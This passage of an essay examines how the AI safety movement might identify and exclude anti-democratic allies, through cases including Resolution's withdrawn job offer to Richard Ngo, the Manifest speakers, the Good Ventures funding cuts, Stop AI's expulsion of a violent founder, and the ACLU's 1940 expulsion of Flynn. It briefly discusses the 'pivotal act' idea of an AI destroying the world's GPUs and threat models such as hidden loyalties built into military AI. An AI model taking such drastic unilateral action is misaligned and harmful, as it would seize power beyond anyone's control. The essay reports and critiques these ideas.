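Someone who applied the list mechanically would also flag some of democracy's defenders. Loewenstein's bans on parties match the first sign, and anyone who calls a rival a threat to democracy nearly matches the second. Levitsky and Ziblatt partly guard against this by counting only baseless claims of crime or foreign control, so anyone who applies their list to a possible partner has to produce evidence.

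### Beliefs, conduct and capability

One way to judge actors is by who they think should rule. This can give a warning before they do any damage, and it is easy to apply to people who publish their opinions. But it penalizes candour, because it excludes a philosopher who admits to doubts about elections and fails to catch someone who wants unchecked power but keeps quiet about it.

Conduct is harder to fake than words. One can look at what people did when they lost a vote, faced a hostile newspaper or had the power to dismiss a critic. But someone who has never had much power may have behaved well only because they lacked the opportunity to do otherwise.

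A test of capability is based on what an actor could do if its intentions changed and who could stop it, whatever its current motives. It identifies well-meaning people whose successors may be worse. Capability alone would also flag every powerful body, including an elected government, so power has to be weighed against the checks on it. Linz could give capability less attention because a would-be dictator needed followers, and others could see him gathering them. AI might now replace those followers. Someone who fails only this test has done nothing wrong, so it makes more sense to ask for limits on their power than to shun them.

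### A writer, a politician, a company and an agency

Judging writers by whether they believe in democracy treats very different people alike. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that a country might be better governed if informed citizens had more political power than uninformed ones. Another writer might urge a president to ignore the courts and dismiss every official who objects. Both would reduce the power of ordinary people, and both match Levitsky and Ziblatt's first sign if it is applied to people who are not running for office, but only the second urges someone to break the law. A writer's opinion of elections matters a great deal to a coalition if he helps draft a proposal for who should control superintelligence, and hardly at all if he only signs its letter about chip exports.

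Both lists work for a politician who rejects an election result, but how he rejects it also matters. Al Gore disputed the Florida count in court in 2000 and conceded after the Supreme Court ruled against him. In January 2021, after courts had turned down his side's challenges, Trump told Georgia's secretary of state in a recorded call that he wanted to "find 11,780 votes", one more than the margin by which he had lost the state. Trump maintains that the election was stolen and that the call was proper. But a candidate who asks an official for votes, unlike one who goes to court, does not accept that somebody else may decide he has lost.

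His allies are harder to classify. Days after that call, 147 Republican members of Congress voted to reject the results of at least one state. Some probably believed the claims of fraud, and others feared their own voters. In 2005, 32 Democrats voted to reject Ohio's result, although their candidate, John Kerry, had already conceded and nobody was trying to stay in office after losing. A coalition that excluded everyone who cast such a vote would lose some of the Republicans it needs to pass a federal law. Linz's standard suggests giving less weight to the vote itself than to what these members have done since, such as whether they still excuse the attempt or have accepted later defeats.

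Neither list fits a company that seeks a decisive lead in AI, an advantage so large that nobody else could catch up or resist. Companies do not run for office, and their statements of principle are usually reassuring. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Its nonprofit board also had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. This is evidence that a formal check may fail when someone tries to use it. It does not make Altman anti-democratic, since boards and executives quarrel for many reasons and the employees were exercising a power of their own. To judge a company's capability, it helps to know whether outsiders can inspect its most advanced systems, whether a government could make it stop, and whether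 it fights rules that would bind it once it was ahead.

How a security agency treats the people who oversee it is more informative than what it is capable of. Secrecy and surveillance are its job, so it would fail any test of capability that ignored the checks on it. In March 2013, a senator asked James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or at least "not wittingly". Three months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Clapper apologised for an answer he called "clearly erroneous", and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The checks worked, but only after Snowden broke the law to inform the public.

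Safety campaigners may find it hard to avoid such agencies, since a treaty on AI chips would probably depend on them to detect cheating. Agencies that watch for enemies of democracy also need oversight. Loewenstein wanted every threatened democracy to have a political police force to do this watching, and he acknowledged that the countries setting one up were following the example of dictatorships.

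### Advocates of a single project

Some safety advocates have wanted one project to control superintelligence because they fear that if many groups can build it, the most careless could cause a catastrophe. They think a careful group should build it first and stop the rest. Yudkowsky called the decisive step a pivotal act, an action that greatly improves humanity's long-term prospects, in practice by preventing anyone else from building a superintelligence that kills everyone. His usual example was an AI that destroys the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems. He used it to show how much power such an act would take and did not propose it as a plan. He now campaigns for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

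In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch argued that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. If a laboratory intends to disable everyone else's computers, for example, rival companies and governments have good reason to race against it or interfere with it. Its employees have to trust whoever would give the order, and may fight over who that should be. Critch also denied that a group should save the world alone just because it might be able to. A laboratory with very capable AI could demonstrate the danger to others and help them enforce rules, which would give the result more legitimacy.

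The disagreement is mainly about whether governments can act in time. People who think governments will fail to do so see Critch's alternative as polite but unlikely to succeed. Each side can cite the events of 2026, because frightening incidents alarmed politicians within weeks, but no government has prohibited superintelligence.

Ngo believes the problem goes beyond a few dramatic plans. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, written while he worked at OpenAI, he calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". It raises large sums, seeks influence inside governments and companies, keeps research secret, recruits students, and favors people who share its fears when hiring and awarding grants. Any group that wants results has to do some of this, and Ngo does not accuse anyone of selfishness. But he thinks the community does more of it than most campaigns because its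 members care so much about effectiveness, feel that time is short, and focus on elites. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether to trust the community's stated motives, since selfish people would often do the same things.

Ngo recommends informing the public and building mechanisms that prevent power from becoming too concentrated. He would put more weight on whether decision-makers are competent and less on whether they already worry about AI. He also asks safety advocates to stop treating it as their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because anyone who believes this will want to control everyone who might prevent that outcome.

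People who advocate a single AI project may sincerely want democracy to survive, so a test of their beliefs can clear them. Under a test of capability, they would pass only if someone could later take the project's power away. Someone certain that the alternative is extinction may accept a project that nobody could stop, because extinction would also leave people without political power. But a frightened group with worse judgment could give the same reason.

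### Accusations against the movement

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, argued that the field's most influential approach rested on moral views that most people do not share. They called it techno-utopian and warned that it could lend support to dangerous measures in the name of preventing catastrophe. They wanted a more diverse field and more democratic ways of turning its research into policy. Someone can accept their criticism of who makes the decisions and still believe that superintelligence might kill everyone.

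According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace much of the AI safety movement's thinking to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They link the two through overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. Silva and Oduro add that AI companies write their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation, so a small group decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe.

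Silva and Oduro also used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers, and found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. This result is partly due to their method. Each paper could belong to only one main category, and they put discrimination under ethics, so a paper about racial harm would rarely count as safety. The origins of an idea are also weak evidence of what its present supporters would do with power. The complaint about company frameworks doesn't depend on the paper count or on the idea's origins, and it is harder to answer.

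Critics on the right make a similar complaint for different reasons. *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, from the partisan newsletter Dossier, accuses Anthropic of building its progressive opinions into its AI. It objects that nobody voted on the "constitution", the company's written principles for its models, and that companies are lobbying for a "government-blessed oligopoly". The article relies heavily on how chatbots answer provocative questions about climate or gender, which reveals little about researchers who study loss of control. But it is right that the public did not vote on the constitution. A company could reply that nobody votes on most products, but that reply is weaker for a product that advises millions of people on politics.

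### Using "undemocratic" to silence opponents

Masley worries about how people use this complaint. He distinguishes two kinds of democracy. Pluralist democracy lets people with very different values share power without forcing one way of life on everybody. Supporters of what he calls homogenising democracy assume that good, powerless people all agree, and treat anyone who disagrees as a servant of the powerful. He imagines a town, 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where residents vote on every new building. The Muslims would probably never get a mosque. The vote would be democratic in one sense, but it would let the majority impose its religion on land that a minority wanted to buy.

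Masley suspects that people who want chatbots to reflect public opinion would dislike the result. In a poll he cites, more Americans had a positive than a negative view of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy. He acknowledges that some respondents may have confused Davis with Thomas Jefferson.

He also quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, about an ethics board of nine outsiders that Google set up to examine its AI. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Campaigners demanded her removal over past remarks that Suleyman himself calls transphobic and homophobic. By his account, three members resigned, James eventually followed, and the board collapsed within a week. He says Google's parent company then lost enthusiasm for a separate plan to give DeepMind a legal duty to consider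 everyone its decisions affected. The campaign to exclude one person left a very powerful company with less scrutiny, although the board could not block anything and Google could have appointed another if it had wanted outside scrutiny.

Popper also thought majority rule was not enough, because a majority can vote for a tyrant, which he described as a paradox of democracy. He argued that people should instead demand a government that answers to the public and tolerates everyone willing to tolerate others. He considered voting the best way to control such a government, though not an infallible one.

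A test that treated every doubt about majority rule as anti-democratic would misjudge some people who want to stop superintelligence. They would rather nobody had it than trust a majority or a small elite with it. They argue that voters in the 1980s might well have approved a plan to "cure" gay people by rewriting their minds without consent. A country can vote out a bad government and can even rebuild democracy after a dictatorship, as Germany did, but a superintelligence might make a majority's mistake permanent.

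### How often a test would be wrong

Even an accurate test will wrongly flag many actors if few of those tested are anti-democratic. Suppose a coalition has 1,000 possible partners, 20 of whom are anti-democratic, and its test flags 80 per cent of those 20 and 5 per cent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 16 partners and wrongly flag 49. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how well any such test works.

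| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-democratic | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not anti-democratic | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The test flags 65 people, about one in four of them (16) correctly. A coalition that excluded all 65 would lose 49 acceptable partners, some of whom might bring votes it needs. Those 49 would also have reason to resent the accusation and tell their friends about it.

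The result depends heavily on how common anti-democratic actors are. If they made up 200 of the 1,000, the same test would flag 200 people, 160 of them correctly. The test would therefore be more reliable among people who were already suspected for some other good reason than among everyone who signs a petition.

A further check on the original 65 would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave about 15 people under suspicion, about 13 of them anti-democratic. But the mistakes would often be related, because two reviewers who read the same hostile article may both believe it. The extra check would also raise the number of anti-democratic people who pass from four to about seven. If one of those seven gained control of a powerful AI system, he could do more harm than the loss of 49 allies, so a coalition also needs to limit what any partner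 can learn or control, including those who pass.

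## How a movement without membership excludes people

The AI safety movement has no membership to revoke, even when people in it agree that someone is dangerous. The people who control jobs, money, venues, websites or public attention decide separately whether to exclude him, and their decisions often conflict. A researcher can lose a job offer over his politics but keep his readers, savings and conference invitations.

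### Who can shut someone out

| Who decides | What the person loses | Where he can appeal | How others find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Salary, colleagues, unpublished research | The managers who decided, and occasionally a court | Usually only if he tells them |
| Funder | The project, unless another donor steps in | The funder's staff or the donor, informally | Published grants, and rumours about refusals |
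| Event host | A platform and the chance to meet people | The organisers, before the event | The guest list, or a public quarrel over it |
| Forum moderator | Posts or an account on one site | The moderators themselves | A moderation log, if the site keeps one |
| Prominent voice | The use of a respected name | Nobody | Immediately, because the statement is public |

Almost always, only the people who made the decision can hear an appeal. US federal law does not stop a private employer from rejecting an applicant for his political opinions, though some states, including California, protect employees' political activity. Forums are the most open about what they do. LessWrong keeps a public log of its moderators' actions, and its readers can make a comment less visible by voting against it.

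Meeting hosts can exclude a whole industry as easily as one person. The organisers of a meeting in New Orleans, for example, kept AI companies out. Funders can exclude people most widely. A researcher turned away by one employer can apply to another, but both employers may depend on the same foundation.

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called part of this activity boundary work. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he studied how scientists persuade the public that some people do science and others do not. He found that scientists drew the boundary differently depending on whom they wanted to keep out. When the Victorian physicist John Tyndall argued against the clergy, he stressed that science was useful and relied on experiment, but against engineers he stressed that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake.

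People in AI safety draw such boundaries too. Many of them admire alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and distrust capabilities research, which makes the systems more powerful. Ngo now thinks he and others should have asked whether anyone could separate the two clearly enough "to figure out who to ostracize". If nobody can, whoever decides which research counts as alignment can favor their friends. A distinction between acceptable allies and enemies of democracy would be open to the same abuse.

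### The job offer to Richard Ngo

In the best-documented recent case, the new research institute Resolution withdrew a job offer to Ngo. Resolution looks for theoretical reasons to trust that an AI system will behave safely, and at its launch it planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, who came from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus. They have a financial reason to worry about recruitment because, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on a combination of successful hiring and the need for computing power.

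In 2026, Resolution offered Ngo a post in agent foundations, the theory of how anything that has goals reasons and acts. He would have worked independently and managed nobody. Irving, Murfet and Hoogland already knew him and had only informal talks with him before making the offer. He signed it a few days later.

Ngo then told Hoogland about a politics curriculum he had written. He suggested running it once more before he started, so that nobody would mistake it for Resolution's work. Its topics include the feminisation of academia, racial differences in IQ and anti-white racism, though it also draws on psychoanalysis and rationalist essays. Hoogland pointed out some controversial parts and arranged a meeting with Murfet. Ngo expected them to raise concerns and perhaps ask him not to run it, but they told him they wanted to withdraw the offer.

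In a later conversation, Ngo learned that Irving was more worried about his tweets. Irving named only one thread, in which Ngo classified and criticised different views of nationhood. It led to a polite exchange with the journalist Kelsey Piper. Irving hoped to hire academics who were new to alignment and feared that such tweets would put them off, though Ngo did not get the impression that any particular candidate had said so. Irving also told Ngo that he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing posts.

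Resolution does not appear to have published its own account, so the public knows its reasons only from Ngo. He describes a dispute about political opinions and hiring. Resolution did not find that he opposes democracy, and he does not report that anyone there accused him of it.

Ngo gave Resolution credit for making the offer when it already had some idea that he was controversial. He thought other organisations would have turned him down sooner. But he thought the withdrawal was wrong in principle, because leaders of research organisations should defend free inquiry. He had earned money from OpenAI shares and could afford to keep speaking, but younger and poorer researchers might learn to keep quiet. He also thought the withdrawal would hurt the research, because evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment, and the most productive research groups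 encourage unusual thinking.

Ngo's last objection concerned power. Resolution plans to automate alignment research, and he feared the same tools would speed up development of more powerful AI. He would trust an organisation with such work only if it could resist pressure, and he was not reassured by one that gave in to vague worries about future recruits. He expected Irving to describe the decision instead as an attempt to create a comfortable place to work.

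Resolution does seem to tolerate disagreement about AI itself. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a researcher joining to work in Ngo's field writes that the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that slowing or stopping the race usually matters more than technical research. But tolerance of these views is little evidence of how Resolution treats political dissent.

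### What the commenters disagreed about

Ngo's post drew a long argument. Zach Stein-Perlman found some of Ngo's attitudes distasteful and thought Resolution was right to fear that Ngo would put off employees or come to represent the organisation, though he did not know what it should have done. He objected less to Ngo's beliefs than to what Ngo chose to share. Another commenter looked through Ngo's 20 most recent posts and found he had reposted one item about the "Great Replacement", the theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, one endorsing "race realism", and one from an account that campaigns for deportations.

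Several people considered that last account openly racist. Ngo answered that he had reposted only one of its posts and had not known what the others were like. He agreed that they were distasteful but declined to call them reprehensible, because he thought the illiberal left used such condemnations to steer society. He later admitted that his first replies had been defensive. He also said that he should have spoken up more about Trump's bad behaviour, including corruption, and that he intended to.

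One reader could not see why Irving had picked out such a mild thread. Another concluded that the worry about recruits was an excuse to exclude a political opponent. The first doubted this, since people who wanted to exclude an opponent would not have offered him a job. The second replied that the people who made the offer had not yet seen the curriculum. Nobody outside Resolution can settle this, because an employer would make the same decision whether it disliked an applicant's politics itself or feared that other people would.

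Commenters also disagreed about which of these motives would be worse. One thought it cowardly to reject someone because his views might upset others, but not to reject him because those views reduced trust in his judgment in work that is partly philosophical and moral. Another replied that there must be some number of lost candidates that would justify the decision without cowardice. That seems right, but nobody has published such a number, and Ngo's account suggests that Resolution was guessing.

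Oliver Habryka thought Ngo's opinions were milder than those of roughly 35 per cent of Americans, and that an organisation that applied the same standard to the left would refuse to work with a very large share of the public. Others replied that talking to Ngo was different from hiring him, and that Resolution mostly recruits from a small, left-leaning profession. One of them also doubted that Ngo represented ordinary Republicans. This critic argued that an institute seeking conservative views the movement lacked should look for religious conservatives or populists like Bannon, since people interested in race and IQ had been around the movement for years.

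### Ngo's argument from scale

Ngo had argued against broad exclusion well before he lost the offer. In his talk on the movement's third wave, given in 2024 and published in 2025, he said that one natural response to the harm a large movement can do is to feel guilty about every mistake, press everyone to aim at exactly the right goals, and exclude anyone who might plausibly skew the result. He thought this might work at a start-up or a charity, but not for a movement that influences governments.

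His reason mainly concerned the people who would do the excluding. He thought politics depended heavily on character, so he did not want guilt-ridden people with a strong sense of duty making sensitive decisions. He also expected nearly everyone to become concerned about AI safety as the technology advanced. Perhaps half of them would then be doing harm, and nobody would know which half, so the movement would have to identify the harmful people before it could exclude them.

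This is a good argument against excluding everyone who might be a bad influence, but it does not rule out excluding a few people for stated reasons. Ngo wanted leaders who do the right things for the right reasons, which also requires somebody to judge character. One reader, Raemon, agreed with much of the talk but objected that "be virtuous" is too vague to act on, because it matters a lot which virtues people have.

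The argument also fits the Resolution case awkwardly, because a nonprofit of 40 to 80 people is much more like the charity where Ngo thought strict selection might work than like a mass movement. But Ngo fears that Resolution's money could draw everyone interested in principled alignment research to it, and its hiring rules would then affect the whole field. At the time of the withdrawal, it was still one of several employers.

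### Yudkowsky and neoreaction

A much earlier case, neoreaction, did concern democracy. Neoreaction is a loose movement, mostly of bloggers, that rejects democracy and wants to replace elected governments with something like a monarchy or a company run by a chief executive. Its best-known writer, Curtis Yarvin, published as Mencius Moldbug. Some of its followers joined discussions on LessWrong, and a former media director of Yudkowsky's institute helped found a neoreactionary blog called More Right.

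In November 2013, the news site TechCrunch published an article on neoreaction that mentioned these connections. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that LessWrong did not acknowledge More Right as an offspring or even link to it. He said that LessWrong supported the Enlightenment, and that any neoreactionary who cited him as a supporter had done so without his consent. He added that he tried not to dismiss ideas merely because they were unpopular, but that the blogger Scott Alexander's long rebuttal of neoreaction had convinced him.

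The disavowal denied neoreactionaries only the use of his name. They could still read and write on the site, and people there answered their arguments. They were always a small minority, and fewer than 1 per cent of respondents to a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers identified with the movement. The disavowal did not stop people from associating them with the site, and more than twelve years later a commenter in the argument over Ngo still described neoreactionaries as closely tied to the circles around LessWrong.

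Yudkowsky's decision was unusually easy because neoreactionaries openly reject democracy. He did not have to guess at anyone's motives or give up a useful ally. A movement disavowing a popular politician who denies being anti-democratic would have to prove its accusation and might lose votes by making it.

### The speakers at Manifest

Event hosts face a harder choice, since a guest brings his reputation to the venue even if he talks about something else. Manifest is a forecasting conference that draws many rationalists and effective altruists. The company behind the prediction market Manifold organised the 2024 conference at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit through which Habryka runs LessWrong, owns Lighthaven.

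Several of the guests had written about race and genetics in ways that critics called racist. One was Richard Hanania, who acknowledged in 2023 that he had written for far-right websites under a false name years earlier and said he no longer held those views. After the conference, an attendee complained on the Effective Altruism Forum about the guests and about conversations on eugenics, and others said such invitations would keep them away. The Guardian then reported on the speakers and Lightcone's part in hosting them. Austin Chen, one of the organisers, publicly defended the choice of guests.

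The two sides were partly arguing about what an invitation means. The organisers took it to mean that a speaker had something interesting to say. The critics thought it also meant that the movement found his other opinions tolerable, and that a Black researcher deciding whether to attend would probably read it that way. Both can be right, because hosts choose their guests but can't control what outsiders conclude from the choice. The organisers could have reduced the problem by explaining in advance how they chose speakers, but that would not have satisfied someone who did not want to meet a particular guest.

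Like the Resolution case, this dispute was mainly about race, and conference organizers could apply either side's rule without learning what a guest thought of elections. But it did show that an invitation can cause trouble for people who had no part in making it. Lightcone rented out the building, and effective altruists who had not attended still had to answer questions about the guests.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

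Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has supplied most of the money for the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. In June 2024, it announced through Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, that it would stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants and would, by default, stop expanding into new causes.

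The announcement did not list all the cuts. It mentioned research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, and a forum user who had heard of other cuts added work on wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates. Affected grantees heard directly, but everyone else had to ask around. Open Philanthropy apologised to grantees for the surprise and admitted that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

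Habryka described the policy as a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions, and not just a narrowing of the foundation's interests. He based this on an email he had received and what he had heard from others. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained a priority for the foundation, but apparently could no longer receive a grant. Habryka had a personal stake, but he also argued more broadly that research on AI is so uncertain that a funder should judge people by their consistency and their record of predictions, not by how their conclusions reflect on the donor. He also believed that the strange projects Good Ventures was dropping had drawn other wealthy donors to the movement, which Moskovitz found hard to believe.

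Moskovitz said reputation was not his only reason. Every grant also took time and energy and sometimes caused him worry, and he did not want that for projects he only half believed in. He had first tried to deal with problem grants one at a time, but found that his impressions when approving a grant were a poor guide to how it would turn out. He concluded that he could not escape responsibility for what his grantees did, and that he would rather give up some valuable projects than carry on.

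Moskovitz also criticised the rationalists' habit of judging a person's ideas on one subject separately from his opinions on others. He thought this had become a purity test, by which rationalists welcomed people with extreme opinions as long as they were right about one unpopular thing. When a forum user said it was unfair to blame rationalists for Hanania's presence at Manifest, he replied that their habit made room for such guests even at other people's events. He wrote that he could not choose the movement's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

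A donor is entitled to stop giving, and most of the areas Good Ventures left had nothing to do with anyone's politics. But Good Ventures was so large that its decision felt like a rule for the whole field. Habryka reported that people had become more afraid to speak or to take on certain work. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect, said he had not intended it, and promised to reduce it if he could.

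The limits also made refusals harder to interpret. A forum user replying to lukeprog in *lukeprog's quick takes* pointed out that Good Ventures had once approved nearly every grant that Open Philanthropy recommended, so outsiders could usually treat a refusal as the staff's judgment of a project. After 2024, the staff might admire a project and still not recommend it because they knew the donors would not fund it. An applicant refused without explanation cannot tell whether to improve his plan, change his associates or look for another donor.

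Applicants had no formal way to appeal the limits, but Good Ventures later relaxed some of them. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again support work on digital minds and consider more proposals in right-of-centre AI policy, case by case.

### The rule against violence

Campaigners agree much more readily about excluding people for violence than for their opinions. Stop AI, a small group whose members block the entrances of AI companies and accept arrest, requires them to remain nonviolent. In November 2025, it announced that one of its founders had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its funds, and that he had renounced nonviolence in statements. The member feared that the founder might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies.

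Stop AI said it had kept him away from the money, told the police, expelled him and disavowed his actions. When members later found his home unlocked and could not find him, they warned the companies and published a statement, although they knew of no specific threat. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices on 21 November because of a reported threat.

Stop AI could expel him because, unlike the movement as a whole, it had members, a bank account and rules that he had agreed to follow. Expelling him protected its funds and reputation, but it could not make him harmless, and a group that expels someone may also lose the chance to monitor him. Stop AI's warnings to the police and the companies probably did more to protect the people at risk.

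PauseAI is a separate organisation that requires its volunteers to stay peaceful and within the law, so a member who renounced nonviolence would break its rules as well. It had fewer ways to exclude someone in April 2026, when a person attacked Sam Altman's home with a petrol bomb and reporters connected the suspect to PauseAI's public chat server, which almost anyone can join. PauseAI condemned the attack, and moderators can remove an account from the server, but the organisation could not dismiss the suspect because he had never held a post in it.

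A rule against violence works well because people can usually tell whether someone has broken it, and the law already forbids violence. Enforcing the rule loses the movement almost no allies, since hardly any senator, church or union wants to be associated with violence. It also applies equally to the left and the right. The difficult cases involve speech, such as John Sherman's remark about burning down laboratories, where listeners may disagree about whether the speaker meant it.

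A rule against violence would not exclude most of the people whom advocates of exclusion fear. An official who has protesters arrested under a new emergency law, or an executive who builds a hidden loyalty into an army's software, need not personally commit any violence, so a movement could enforce the rule perfectly and still help such a person into power.

### What exclusion costs, and what doing nothing costs

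Excluding one person can unintentionally silence others. A junior researcher who sees Ngo lose a job may stop writing about immigration, and perhaps also about whether his employer's safety plan works. Employers may react by checking applicants' politics earlier, as one commenter on the Resolution case expected. Quietly rejecting an applicant at the first stage would avoid a public quarrel, but the applicant would never learn the reason and so could not contest it.

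Exclusion can also cause resentment. Geoffrey Miller, who had already complained that the community ostracised people on the right, could cite the Resolution case as further evidence. Irving said he would have treated left-wing posts the same way. That is the right answer in principle, but outsiders will believe it only when they see an organisation turn away someone on the left for the same reason.

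The loss of access to one political party is harder to measure. Before he lost the offer, Ngo told Resolution that hiring someone on the right would probably gain it political influence, and that typical effective altruist views were a bigger liability with the Trump administration than his own. He blamed the movement's weak position partly on its closeness to the Democrats. One commenter replied that bipartisan bills showed the movement was doing reasonably well, and that AI would become a partisan issue whatever a few thousand rationalists did.

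Reaching new political groups has required more than money. lukeprog wrote that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for a certain kind of policy group working on catastrophic risks from AI, but years of searching had turned up only a few proposals good enough to recommend. Suitable founders may be rare, or some may have chosen to work elsewhere because of earlier signals about who was welcome.

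The harm of doing nothing is easy to overlook because the people it drives away, such as an academic who doesn't apply to Resolution or a forecaster who skips Manifest, seldom announce their decision. Moskovitz is an exception. He withdrew money partly because he did not want to answer for people the rationalists had tolerated, which suggests that the harm can be large. Habryka would reply that a community that drops people to please a donor loses the independence that made it worth funding. Both effects probably exist, and nobody has measured which is larger.

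The case for acting early is stronger when an anti-democratic partner would gain real power. An employer can apologise for withdrawing an offer and make another one, but it cannot take back research it has shared. The case for keeping someone off a panel or deleting his comments is much weaker, because he gains little from taking part and his critics can answer him.

An organisation can often limit the harm it fears from a person without excluding them completely. Ngo had offered to keep Resolution's name off his Twitter profile, and to run his curriculum before he joined. These steps might not have reassured an academic who disliked his tweets, since colleagues would still have known where he worked. But Resolution could have tried them for a few months, or asked some of the academics it hoped to recruit whether they would mind.

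## What happened when earlier movements expelled anti-democratic members

In three of the best-known disputes over anti-democratic members of American movements, the accused were Communists or people who worked with them. The Communist Party of the United States supported Stalin's dictatorship and changed its policies when Moscow did. Its members often joined other groups and voted there as a bloc, sometimes without admitting that they belonged to the party. Two other disputes concerned a conspiracy theorist on the right and a group of environmentalists who opposed immigration. All five are famous because they were bitter, so they may not be typical. Nobody can know how each movement would have fared if it had left the accused alone.

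| Case | Accusation | Test | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Civil Liberties Union, 1940 | A board member belonged to the Communist Party | Party membership | The board, by its chairman's casting vote | The organisation grew, and apologised in 1976 |
| Americans for Democratic Action, 1947–48 | Henry Wallace's supporters worked with Communists | Willingness to work with Communists | The founders of a new organisation | Wallace won 2.4 per cent of the vote |
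| Congress of Industrial Organizations, 1949–50 | Union leaders served the Communist Party | Whether a union's positions followed the party's | Convention delegates and the executive board | The federation lost about a million members |
| *National Review*, 1962–65 | The John Birch Society's leader spread wild falsehoods | The editors' judgment of his claims | A magazine editor and his colleagues | The society kept growing for several years |
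| Sierra Club, 2004 | Opponents of immigration wanted to take over the board | Links to outside groups | The club's voting members | The challengers lost heavily |

### The ACLU and Elizabeth Gurley Flynn

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) defends constitutional rights in court, often for people its own members dislike. Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, a labour organiser who had led free speech campaigns since 1909, helped found it. She joined the Communist Party in 1937 while on the ACLU's board. The board knew this when it unanimously re-elected her two years later, according to Jacobin's *When the ACLU Betrayed Elizabeth Gurley Flynn and the Left* (2020).

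Many of her colleagues changed their minds after August 1939, when Stalin made a pact with Hitler and American Communists stopped campaigning against fascism almost overnight. Factions also hamstrung the board, and Post (1995) devotes a chapter of his thesis on the affair to them. Meanwhile Martin Dies, who chaired a congressional committee on un-American activities, was looking for Communists in liberal groups. He publicly cleared the ACLU in October 1939 after meeting two of its lawyers. Critics have long suspected a bargain, though nobody has proved one.

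On 5 February 1940, the ACLU barred from its governing committees and staff anyone who publicly supported totalitarian dictatorship or belonged to an organisation that supported it. The rule also covered fascists, but according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *ACLU Expels Elizabeth Gurley Flynn from Board of Directors*, virtually everyone believed it was mainly directed at Flynn. Harry Ward, the ACLU's chairman for twenty years, resigned in protest.

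Flynn refused to resign and attacked the decision in two articles, which her accusers then added to the charge of party membership. On 7 May the board debated her case until early the next morning. It split evenly on the membership charge, and the new chairman, John Haynes Holmes, broke the tie against her. Ordinary members had no say, since a National Committee of about 70 people elected both its own members and the board (ACLU, 1937).

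The rule was easy to apply to Flynn because she had never hidden her party membership, but her openness also meant that everyone could already take her loyalties into account. Several other board members belonged to the party in secret, and they could go on voting after her removal.

The next generation of ACLU lawyers regarded the expulsion as the organisation's original sin. Neuborne, who later became the ACLU's legal director, shared that view when he joined the staff in 1967, but he reconsiders it in *Of Pragmatism and Principle* (2006). He now thinks the case for keeping senior Communists out of policy-making posts was much stronger than people assume, because the ACLU could not have defended the Constitution credibly if it had looked like an arm of the party. He also stresses that Flynn lost her seat on the board but kept her membership.

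Neuborne's main evidence is a comparison between the ACLU and the American Committee for Protection of Foreign Born, an immigrants' rights group that ACLU founder Roger Baldwin also set up. In 1940 both groups were successful enough to receive birthday greetings from President Roosevelt. The Committee, unlike the ACLU, welcomed Communists into key positions. By 1944 it was attacking the ACLU for challenging the detention of Japanese Americans, because the Communist Party opposed any help for people it considered pro-Japanese. Neuborne believes that the Committee later put the party's strategy ahead of its own clients in a Supreme Court case on deportation, *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy*, with disastrous results for immigrants.

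One pair of organisations is weak evidence, and these two differed from the start. The Committee grew out of earlier efforts to defend foreign-born radicals, so Communists may have shaped it well before 1940. The ACLU was not fearless about the detention camps even after it removed Flynn, since its national leaders told their West Coast lawyers not to attack Roosevelt's underlying order. But Neuborne's comparison identifies a specific harm to look for, that of a partner who abandons the people a group exists to protect when an outside authority tells him to.

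The expulsion also weakened the ACLU's protests on behalf of other people. Neuborne acknowledges that the group found it harder to object when the government pursued Communists, and that its complaints about the Dies committee's demands for party membership lists were rejected in 1940. In 1951 the ACLU wrote the rule into its constitution, and a rival group, the ECLC (1966), complained that the ACLU had eventually extended it from officers to members. Files released in 1977 showed that some ACLU officials had given the FBI information about suspected Communists in its branches during the 1950s.

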